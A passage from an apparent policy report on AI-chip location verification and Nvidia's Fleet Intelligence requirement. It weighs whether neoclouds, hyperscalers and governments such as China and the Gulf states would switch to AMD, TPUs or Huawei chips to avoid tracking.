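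The inference from Nvidia's margin is weaker because the company may charge less today than it could. Customers who stay with CUDA are likely to buy again, and high prices encourage hyperscalers to design their own chips. If each sale brings future business worth another 10 percent of the price, the left side of the rule becomes 0.848 and the elasticity falls to about 1.18. Buyers would then be less ready to leave than the margin suggests.

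Short supply has the opposite effect. If Nvidia can't make more chips, it may raise prices until demand matches supply, and part of its margin then reflects scarcity instead of customer loyalty. If scarcity accounts for 20 percent of the price, the left side becomes 0.548 and the elasticity rises to about 1.82. Nvidia might instead keep its price below that level and let customers queue. If a buyer then left because of a location check, the next customer in the queue would buy those chips and Nvidia's sales would not fall.

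## Whether rival chips would come without the features

A buyer willing to leave Nvidia still needs another chip that lacks the feature and a supplier who can deliver it.

The easiest way to avoid the governance features may be to use Nvidia chips that aren't subject to them. Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States, so American neoclouds and hyperscalers can buy the same hardware without it. It also appears not to cover a foreign ministry buying chips for its own use. An AI developer who dislikes Fleet Intelligence could leave a Malaysian cloud company and rent Nvidia chips from an American one.

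Nobody outside Nvidia knows yet how much buyers would avoid by choosing rival chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, said which chip generations the requirement covers, or explained what happens to operators that decline. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so avoiding it saves no fee. Nvidia also plans to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

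### AMD

AMD has avoided taking a clear position of its own on location verification. CSIS noted in 2025 that AMD, Intel and Nvidia had neither endorsed nor openly opposed the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents AMD, according to NBC News, so the association can argue against the bill while AMD stays quiet.

The safeguards AMD describes publicly mostly apply to customers rather than chips. Scurry, testifying for AMD before a Senate committee, said that every order must pass an export compliance review and that software blocks prohibited sales. In its August 2026 quarterly report, AMD also lists audits of distributors and cooperation with law enforcement, and acknowledges that these may not fully prevent diversion. Little of this would show where a chip is a year after delivery. AMD has not announced anything like Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds, so AMD's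 chips apparently still come without a location check.

AMD might need longer than Nvidia to add a location check. Its EPYC server processors can already produce signed attestations, and they often sit in the same servers as AMD's Instinct AI chips. A server at a known location could time an EPYC processor's replies, but this would locate only the processor. A smuggler could leave the processors in Kuala Lumpur and send the AI chips to Shenzhen. To prevent that, each AI chip would have to sign its own replies, or the server would have to keep proving that the same AI chips were still attached. AMD appears to have published less than Nvidia about what its AI chips can sign, so outsiders can't easily tell how much work remains.

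AMD also has commercial reasons to wait. It warns investors that it could be at a disadvantage if competitors escape export restrictions that apply to its own products. If only Nvidia's chips had the feature, AMD would have the advantage. Adding a check voluntarily could also cause problems for AMD in China, where it still sells some chips. AMD reports that two Chinese decrees issued in 2026 expand the authorities' power to act against foreign companies that help enforce other countries' export controls.

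AMD is courting the buyers who are most likely to worry about foreign control. AMD (2026) presents its MI430X chip as a product for sovereign AI and names the Saudi company HUMAIN among the customers deploying its Helios racks. AMD's pitch is about national computing capacity and includes no promise of freedom from tracking.

The Malaysian company would need American permission to buy an AMD cluster, just as it would for an Nvidia one. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers both companies' advanced chips.

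A licence can carry conditions, and AMD warns that some could be onerous for its customers. Under its current licences for China, each MI325 chip must first go through an inspection in the United States, which adds a 25 percent tariff. Commerce could plausibly make a location check a condition of an AMD licence without waiting for Congress.

Congress also tends to define the chips its bills cover by performance, not by manufacturer. The Chip Security Act would cover AMD's advanced chips, and a separate December 2025 bill that would have frozen licences for sales to China also included chips from AMD and Google, as Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) reports.

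### Google and Amazon

Most customers of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips rent them inside data centres that Google or Amazon runs, so these companies don't need landmark servers to know which country their chips are in. Google still tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google did not respond to a request for comment.

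Google owns the chips it tracks, so this tracking is not strictly a governance feature. A customer who objects only to outsiders monitoring the hardware might not mind it. But a customer who moved to TPUs to avoid tracked chips would probably still end up using them.

Renting can also give a privacy-sensitive customer less control than owning a tracked Nvidia chip. The operator of a location check learns roughly where a chip is. A cloud provider knows the exact building, the customer's name, and how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. The provider also controls the building and the maintenance, and can suspend the account. Encryption may keep the customer's data from the provider's staff, but it can't stop the provider from ending the service. An owner who loses confidence in a location check can disconnect the chips from the network and keep using them while disputing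 the check with inspectors, an option a tenant doesn't have.

American law adds to the difference. Courts can order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad. The November rule also requires a licence for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, so providers will need to find out who their large customers are and who owns them, information that a location check does not collect.

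Renting does have one advantage for a buyer who fears being cut off. A tenant that lost access would have to move its work but could stop paying, while the Malaysian company could lose a $200 million cluster. An AI developer whose software already runs on several kinds of chip may reasonably prefer the tenant's risk.

A government that wants to own its machines would need the chips in its own building. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered about $21 billion of complete TPU racks, a sign that TPUs were starting to reach customers as hardware and not only as a cloud service. But TPUs are still far from being a product that a ministry or a small neocloud could order. The same month, Amazon announced a service that puts Trainium or Nvidia chips in a customer's own data centre, but Amazon still operates them.

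Ownership would also change how the Chip Security Act applied. Google could rely on company declarations for TPUs in its own data centre in Malaysia, and its tenants might never notice. If Google sold the same TPUs to a Malaysian company that ran them itself, Google would give up the control that those declarations require. The buyer would have more independence than a tenant, but would also be more likely to face audits or pings.

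### Huawei and other Chinese makers

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative from a supplier outside US government control, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR lagged behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

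Huawei also has few chips to sell. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much computing capacity:

6.89 million × 1% ≈ 69,000 B300 equivalents

6.89 million × 2% ≈ 138,000 B300 equivalents

To match 4,000 B300s, each with five to eight times the performance of an Ascend chip, the Malaysian company would need 20,000 to 32,000 Ascends. That is between 3 and 6 percent of Huawei's output for the whole year, and running them would take extra space, power and cabling.

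These figures are for production, and exports must be lower because Chinese companies want the same chips. Solid export figures for 2026 are scarce. The best-known attempt at a foreign sale was in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that a national project would use 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. The government quickly distanced itself from the announcement, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in the country. Later that year, Huawei reportedly offered a few thousand older chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Even if every offer had led to a sale, there would have been little effect on Nvidia's sales.

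Other Chinese chipmakers make little difference to this. CSIS names Biren and Moore Threads as central to China's drive for independence in AI, and Transformer adds Cambricon, but their main market is in China. Transformer also mentions reported efforts to triple China's AI chip production in 2026, but China makes a very small share of the world's supply, so tripling its output would still leave little for export.

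Buyers abroad also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without American authorisation could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made these chips with American technology. The same reasoning could extend to newer models. BIS first said the rule applied anywhere in the world, then softened its announcement without withdrawing the warning. A neocloud that also wants licences for American chips could jeopardise its next Nvidia or AMD order by installing a single Huawei cluster. That risk matters much less to a company that Washington has already cut off.

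Buying from China also raises a problem of trust. Several American allies have kept Huawei out of their 5G phone networks, partly because Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A European bank that dislikes the idea of Washington knowing where its chips are is unlikely to be more comfortable with Beijing knowing. A buyer would also have trouble confirming that one of Huawei's Ascend chips had no tracking function, since Huawei controls the firmware.

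Perhaps for that reason, the "tracking-free" chip that ITI predicted remains mostly a prediction. CGTN's 2025 article was commentary from a state broadcaster, not an offer from a chipmaker. A Huawei salesperson could still privately promise a chip without tracking, and a government that already trusted Huawei might believe it.

### Europe and Israel

CSIS doesn't name a product from France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel that buyers looking for a neutral supplier would choose, and there is no obvious candidate for a large training cluster.

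ASML, the most important Dutch chip company, makes the machines that produce chips, not AI chips. Axelera in the Netherlands and VSORA in France are start-ups that design chips for inference. France's SiPearl designs general-purpose processors for supercomputers, which usually need separate AI chips as well. Germany's Infineon is strong in chips for cars and power supplies. Israel has a lot of expertise in AI hardware, but much of it is within American companies, including Intel, which bought the AI chip designer Habana Labs in 2019. South Korea, which CSIS leaves out, may be closer to offering an alternative for inference through FuriosaAI and Rebellions.

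European-designed chips would not necessarily be free of US control either. CSIS notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A European designer would probably depend on TSMC and on American design software, and US export rules already apply to some foreign chips made with American technology. If European chips became a popular way to avoid tracking, the US government could try to impose the same conditions on them.

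### How the choices compare

| Alternative | Available now | Comparable to Nvidia's chips | Outside US control | Free of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD chips | Yes, subject to supply and licences | Often for inference, less certain for training | No | Apparently, while only Nvidia has it |
| Rented TPUs or Trainium | Yes | For many workloads | No | In name only, since the provider knows where its chips are |
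| TPUs on the buyer's own site | For very few buyers | For many workloads | No | Unclear |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | In small numbers | No | Mostly, but with legal risk | Probably free of American checks, but hard to verify |
| European and Israeli chips | Mainly for smaller or specialised uses | No | Only partly | Probably, for now |

As long as only Nvidia chips have the feature, AMD is the one good alternative for a buyer who objects to it and wants chips for its own data centre. If a rule required the feature from all American vendors, AMD would no longer be a way to avoid it. The buyer would have to choose between weak chips, scarce chips, and a cloud provider that knows more about the customer than any location check would reveal.

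Even then, vendors might have different features. CSET recommends that regulators initially let each responsible company choose its own verification method, and impose a particular method only after a testing period. AMD might then rely on inspections while Nvidia used pings. An air-gapped laboratory that could admit an inspector but not open a network connection would have a reason to prefer AMD, even though both companies were following the same law.

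The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, applies the requirement to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. AMD chips already running in Kuala Lumpur when the rule took effect would therefore seem to fall outside it as long as they stayed where they were. A buyer who objected to tracking could place a large AMD order before the deadline, possibly as late as December 2027, and use those chips for years without a check. It would face the rule when it replaced the chips or tried to resell them.

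## How cloud companies and AI developers have responded

Nvidia now requires some customers to use the monitoring software Fleet Intelligence, and AMD has announced no such requirement. Those customers face roughly the choice that the three views disagree about, so this is the closest thing to a real test of how buyers react. But the requirement was only five days old on 5 December 2026, and it applies to one unusual group of buyers.

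### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia first described the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to keep AI chips running by spotting hot spots, power spikes and failing parts early. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement, and it repeated that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that although Nvidia couldn't switch off a smuggled chip that appeared in the data, it could probably work out how the chip had reached its location.

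Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with the service to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg.

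On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "non-US Neocloud providers", to support BIS audits. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, Bloomberg called the wider compliance overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

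Hyperscalers and American neoclouds are exempt, but it is not clear what "non-US" means. IREN, one of the early users named by Nvidia, began in Australia but runs data centres in North America. It may or may not be exempt, depending on whether Nvidia goes by where a company comes from or where its chips are.

### What Nvidia receives

A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and registers it with Nvidia. The agent sends readings to a service that Nvidia hosts, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the agent also collects signed measurements of each chip's configuration. Nvidia compares these, normally once a day, with reference values from its own firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail.

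The evidence about location is weaker. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* has customers sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. An auditor can't rely on these labels, because a smuggler could label a rack in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places. Each server's internet address gives a further clue, and the terms of a related Nvidia attestation service, meant for research and development, allow Nvidia to collect the customer's internet address and the chip's identity.

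Most of the data has nothing to do with location. NVIDIA (2026) lists what the agent monitors in its technical documentation:

| Data | Use to the owner | What Nvidia might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and configuration | Finding tampered or outdated chips | Which chips the company has |
| Power, temperature, memory and utilisation | Finding idle or overheating chips | When large jobs start, stop or crash |
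| Network activity | Finding slow connections | How many machines work on the same job |
| Drivers and software containers | Finding faulty installations | Possibly what kind of software the customer runs |

Fleet Intelligence is therefore also a detailed usage meter. If the Malaysian company's 4,000 chips each reported their utilisation once a minute, Nvidia would receive:

4,000 × 60 × 24 = 5.76 million readings a day

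A single monthly total was enough to suggest when a developer had trained a large model. These readings could show the hour training started and every interruption. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, although customers can change this.

Nvidia does offer some protection. The agent can't modify the server, it collects only data about the machine, and its source code is public. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, lists an option to turn off individual components. A neocloud could perhaps use it to withhold utilisation data while still proving where its chips are, but Nvidia has not said whether this would satisfy the requirement. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia also has not said whether BIS would get the data outside audits.

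The direct overhead looks as small as supporters of location checks predicted. The agent should use less than 1 percent of a server's processor time and less than 500 megabytes of memory, or 0.025 percent of the memory in a two-terabyte server.

An owner can also turn off the reporting with one command, and the chips will keep working. The worried director at the Malaysian company would therefore have little reason to fear that this software could disable a $200 million cluster. A more reasonable fear would be that Nvidia might refuse the company's next order.

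### Adoption and early reactions

Nvidia has not said what share of its chips the 100,000 enrolled in Fleet Intelligence represent, but its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter gives a sense of scale. If each chip brought in between $50,000 and $100,000, including its share of the rack and networking equipment, Nvidia sold about 1.1 to 2.2 million chips in that quarter:

100,000 ÷ 2.2 million ≈ 5%

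100,000 ÷ 1.1 million ≈ 9%

The enrolled chips thus equal less than a tenth of one quarter's sales, and a smaller share of all the chips in service. Six months after the general release, most owners had evidently not enrolled, even though the tool was free. This doesn't mean that they objected to it, since hyperscalers have their own monitoring systems and some smaller owners may never have looked at it. Some owners who enrolled may have wanted partner status in Southeast Asia more than the software.

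The most favourable customer statement comes from Lambda, an American neocloud that tried the service early. Nvidia's launch post quotes Lambda's chief scientist, Chuan Li, who praised the alerts and reports about the health of its chips but did not mention location. The statement suggests that customers will accept a tool with tracking functions if it helps them run their machines, although Lambda is exempt from the new requirement.

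International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a regional hub in Malaysia, is closer to the affected market. Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped the company get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". He complained instead about the new US licensing rules, which he called "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

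This comment fits the view that buyers might welcome a check that speeds up their licences. But it is a single comment from a seller, made on the day of the announcement. International Computer Concepts is not a neocloud, so it would be promising something Nvidia does not require of it.

No neocloud outside the United States is publicly known to have refused the tool, cancelled an order or moved one to AMD because of it. None seems to have publicly welcomed it either. Five days is too short to read much into this. Nvidia has not set a start date, and neoclouds usually plan a large cluster many months before the chips arrive. A neocloud that intended to leave Nvidia would also have good reason to keep quiet until it had secured chips from another supplier.

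### Other changes in November

If a foreign neocloud switched to AMD now, the tracking requirement might not be the reason. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that server makers including Dell and Supermicro had been told to suspend shipments of Nvidia's AI chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. A Malaysian company that needed chips in December might look for another supplier because Nvidia's weren't arriving, although AMD's chips would also need a licence.

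Nvidia also began telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to companies that are not Chinese, as Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relays from the *Financial Times*. For some neoclouds this would cost far more than any location check. If Chinese tenants provided 70 percent of the Malaysian company's $105 million in annual rent, it would have to replace 21 percentage points of that rent:

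21% × $105 million ≈ $22 million a year

The direct cost of a location check, on the generous estimate, was $1 million a year.

The US government added its own limit in the November rule, which requires an overseas data centre to have a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 counts for roughly 16,000 points, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. The limit also applies to AMD's advanced chips, so a neocloud might respond by buying fewer chips from any supplier.

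Customers also had reasons to worry about Nvidia itself. Huang resigned in November, reportedly under pressure from the board, which reinstated him 11 days later. CRN, the trade publication Martin writes for, had reported early signs that an investigation involving Huang was unnerving customers. A buyer who turned to AMD that month may have wanted a supplier with fewer political problems, regardless of Fleet Intelligence.

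### Hyperscalers

Hyperscalers, the buyers with the most freedom to leave Nvidia, are also its largest customers. They reportedly provided about $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter, or about 56 percent, while all other customers provided about $47.5 billion.

Foreign neoclouds are only part of the remaining 44 percent, which also includes American neoclouds, AI developers, ordinary companies and governments. If they accounted for a quarter of it, they would spend about $11.9 billion every three months. Nvidia would then lose about as much revenue from hyperscalers moving 1 percent of their spending as from foreign neoclouds moving 5 percent of theirs.

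Hyperscalers would probably not mind a coarse location check much, since they already track their own machines. They would have more reason to object to sending Nvidia a stream of utilisation data, which could reveal, for example, when Amazon was leaving Nvidia's chips idle and using its own instead.

If Nvidia extended the requirement to them, hyperscalers would probably negotiate before leaving. They could offer company declarations or reports from their own monitoring systems instead. Because they spend $60 billion a quarter, they would have a good chance of getting an exception, and Nvidia would have little reason to risk their business over data it could get from them in another form.

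### Neoclouds

Neoclouds have much less bargaining power. Faisal cites a report in *The Information* that neoclouds now get no chips from Nvidia until they have told it who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs. If a data centre falls behind schedule, Nvidia can take back the chips meant for it. Demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia's decisions about who gets chips largely determine which neoclouds can grow.

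A customer list may be more sensitive than a building's location. Combined with readings from the chips, the list could help Nvidia work out which tenant was running a large job. Nvidia also operates hundreds of thousands of chips in its own DGX Cloud, so some neoclouds may see the company as a competitor as well as a supplier. Yet if they hand over their customer lists to get chips, they are unlikely to refuse a location tool.

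Many also depend on Nvidia for money. Press reports in October 2026 put its financial backing for neoclouds at more than $170 billion. Part of this consists of the lease commitments that reassure neoclouds' lenders. Suppose the Malaysian company had borrowed $160 million for its cluster and lenders would charge two percentage points more without Nvidia's support:

2% × $160 million = $3.2 million a year

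That is more than three times the direct cost of the check, not counting any tenants the company would lose by switching to AMD.

This dependence has limits. A neocloud with little backing from Nvidia has less to lose, particularly if its tenants mainly run popular open models that already work on AMD chips. Nvidia also needs neoclouds, because they help it reach customers without going through hyperscalers that sell rival chips. If Nvidia keeps adding conditions, some neoclouds may buy a small AMD cluster as insurance while still ordering mostly from Nvidia. This would be a partial defection, though neither company would likely announce it as one.

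### AI developers and regulated firms

AI developers that run their own Nvidia machines are apparently exempt, but those that rent from foreign neoclouds may still encounter the tool. A developer that rents whole servers often controls the operating system, where the agent has to run. The neocloud would then need the developer's permission to install it. The developer might refuse, or ask to turn off the utilisation readings.

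If the developer moved to an American cloud company that uses the same Nvidia chips, Nvidia would lose little, but the foreign neocloud could lose its biggest customer. The first commercial effect of Fleet Intelligence could therefore be to shift business between cloud companies, which would not show up in Nvidia's or AMD's sales figures.

Developers would probably object more to sharing the readings than the location. Competitors can often learn where a large data centre is from public announcements, but the timing of a training run is usually secret.

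For a bank or hospital, the main difficulty would be getting the connection to Nvidia approved. The agent's offline mode writes readings to local files, which a bank could check before sharing them. These files would be useful for reporting the chips' condition, but they wouldn't show where the chips were, because a file carried out on a drive has no meaningful reply time.

These firms could also move to AMD, but they have little reason to while they can buy Nvidia chips directly without the requirement. No developer or regulated firm is publicly known to have moved work because of Fleet Intelligence.

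### Why the first results may mislead

Nvidia first imposed the requirement on buyers who find it hard to refuse. If nearly all of them comply, this will show that foreign neoclouds tolerate the tool, but other customers could still react differently.

Suppose, for illustration, that every buyer dislikes the requirement as much as a 3 percent price increase. Foreign neoclouds would lose 15 percent of the value of a purchase by switching, so none would leave. Hyperscalers would also lose far more than 3 percent by switching most of their orders, but only 1 percent on a tenth of them. If Nvidia imposed the requirement on hyperscalers, that tenth would move to other chips, and Nvidia would lose about $6 billion a quarter. Someone who had watched only the neoclouds would have expected no loss.

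Customers who enrolled their chips before the requirement mostly chose to use the tool, so they were probably the ones who valued the monitoring most or minded the tracking least. Their choice is not a good guide to how a privacy-sensitive customer with other options would respond.

By contrast, if many foreign neoclouds did leave, they would be giving up scarce chips and perhaps financial support. Their departure would therefore be strong evidence that the requirement drives buyers away, unless the other changes in November could explain it. But foreign neoclouds may distrust Washington more than American hyperscalers do, so a heavy loss among them would not necessarily predict a heavy loss elsewhere.

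A comparison between European and American neoclouds would be more informative than the raw number of departures. Both groups have to give Nvidia their customer lists, and neither is in the five countries that the November licensing rule singles out. Only the European ones have to use Fleet Intelligence. If AMD's share of new orders rose from 10 to 16 percent among European neoclouds and from 10 to 14 percent among American ones, the extra increase would be:

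(16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 2 percentage points

Researchers would need several quarters of order data to make the comparison. Nvidia does not publish its sales to European neoclouds, so researchers would have to compile the figures from the neoclouds' accounts and announcements.

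## How governments have responded

Governments have had much longer to react than foreign neoclouds. American legislators proposed tracking exported chips in May 2025, and critics soon predicted that foreign governments would turn away from Nvidia. Since then, China has restricted purchases, the Gulf states have accepted strict conditions to get American chips, and European governments have tried to rely less on American technology while still equipping their public data centres with American chips.

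### China's complaint about the H20

The H20 is a weakened data-centre chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits on China. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the chip.

In the statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking and location features, and that American AI experts had reportedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC did not cite any flaw found in the H20.

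The regulator was therefore reacting to a proposal, which supports TechNet's argument that the mere perception of foreign visibility could provoke officials. Transformer also argues that the Chip Security Act added to China's concerns. No other government is publicly known to have named location verification as a reason to distrust Nvidia's chips.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Nvidia faced fines of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) at that stage. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and Geopolitechs reports that other Chinese companies also became wary of Micron.

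Chinese officials discouraged companies from using Nvidia chips without waiting for a formal review. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that they had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the Cyberspace Administration of China then told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop ordering H20s until the government finished a security review. China's economic planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

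Nvidia's reported H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, most of which came before the American ban, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended that October. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

### What Beijing let companies buy

In November 2025, Chinese authorities told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. It was unclear whether the guidance covered the whole country, but most Chinese data centres had received some state money. The guidance also affected AMD and Intel, whereas the July summons had concerned only Nvidia.

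A month later President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

China then kept most of the chips out. Customs officials said that month that H200s could not enter the country but gave no reason, according to Reuters sources cited by Zakomoldina. Other officials told technology companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary, such as for research with universities. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* suggests that Beijing may have wanted leverage in its talks with Washington.

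The restrictions later loosened a little. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s had arrived by August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were in warehouses in Hong Kong. If six companies had received 10,000 each, Beijing would have admitted 60,000 chips, a tenth of the number held in Hong Kong.

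On 17 November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the October quarter and was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The Hong Kong figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, is hard to square with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 per chip:

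$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

600,000 × $30,000 = $18 billion

Unless the estimate is too high, most of the stockpile must therefore date from other quarters or not yet count as Nvidia sales. In any case, Chinese companies received far fewer H200s than the United States was willing to let them buy.

### Security, self-sufficiency and American limits

If Beijing were worried only about backdoors in Nvidia's chips, it would keep those chips out of sensitive places and leave other foreign chips alone. Some of its decisions fit the first part of this pattern. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that China planned to let companies use H200s commercially but, on security grounds, bar them from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies.

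Other decisions make more sense as support for Chinese chipmakers. The rule for state-funded data centres excluded every foreign supplier. Asia Times, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that officials asked companies why they needed H20s instead of Chinese chips. Officials also considered requiring buyers of H200s to purchase some Chinese chips. In July 2026, they told companies that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. A backdoor would be at least as dangerous in a cluster training a company's most valuable model as in one used for inference, but Chinese chips are better able to replace Nvidia's in inference.

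Pride and fear of dependence also influenced China's response. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted" to American technology. Engadget reports that Chinese officials found such comments insulting and looked for ways to stop purchases. Lutnick's remark may have hurt H20 sales more than the Chip Security Act did, although the timing makes their effects hard to separate.

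*Acceleration or Autonomy*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary for CSET, identifies four objections to buying the H200: Washington could cut off the supply, imports would hold back Chinese chipmakers, the chips might contain surveillance or shutdown functions, and developers would become more dependent on CUDA. Only the objection about surveillance and shutdown functions concerns governance features. Commentators had reason to fear losing supply even without a kill switch, since the United States had halted H20 exports in April 2025.

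American export limits explain another part of Nvidia's losses. Washington has never allowed China to buy the full Blackwell chips, so the lack of Chinese orders for them is not evidence of Chinese distrust. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the January policy as a mixed signal, because Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress considered restricting remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese company planning a data centre could reasonably avoid a supplier whose government might reverse its policy before delivery.

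Many Chinese buyers still wanted the chips. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

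Even some sensitive institutions continued to buy Nvidia chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examines Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and identifies universities and research institutions as a key channel for restricted AI hardware. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show*, describes procurement records of an October 2026 purchase of H200s by a university with close ties to the Chinese military. The university's staff may have worried about backdoors and decided the computing power was worth the risk.

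The Chinese government also wanted its companies to keep some access to Nvidia's chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures when the United States moved in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips abroad. Companies that rent don't have the hardware in Chinese data centres, but they still use it to run their models and process their data.

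The H20 case shows that a government can use a proposed American feature as grounds for blocking purchases, and that companies will obey even when they would rather buy. This is a commercial risk for Nvidia. But the case is weak evidence about whether buyers would switch to rival chips if only Nvidia's had the feature, because China did not tell its companies to buy from AMD instead.

China is also an unusual buyer. American export controls exist largely to restrict its access to chips, so it has a direct interest in opposing a tool that enforces them. It has its own chipmakers, which Wang and Delach say it is subsidising with as much as $70 billion, and it can tell private companies what to order. Malaysia has no domestic substitute for Nvidia's chips and would gain much less from copying China's policy.

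### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are better evidence about wealthy sovereign buyers without a large domestic chip industry. Both accepted much closer American oversight than a daily ping would involve.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced plans with the UAE for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The department said American companies would operate the data centres and that the two governments would jointly regulate access to the computing power, reserving it for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The White House said the UAE also committed to bring its national security rules closer to US rules and to protect American technology from diversion.

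In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor. The announcement did not include the licences, so it is unclear from it whether the conditions include surprise inspections, pings or reports on individual customers.

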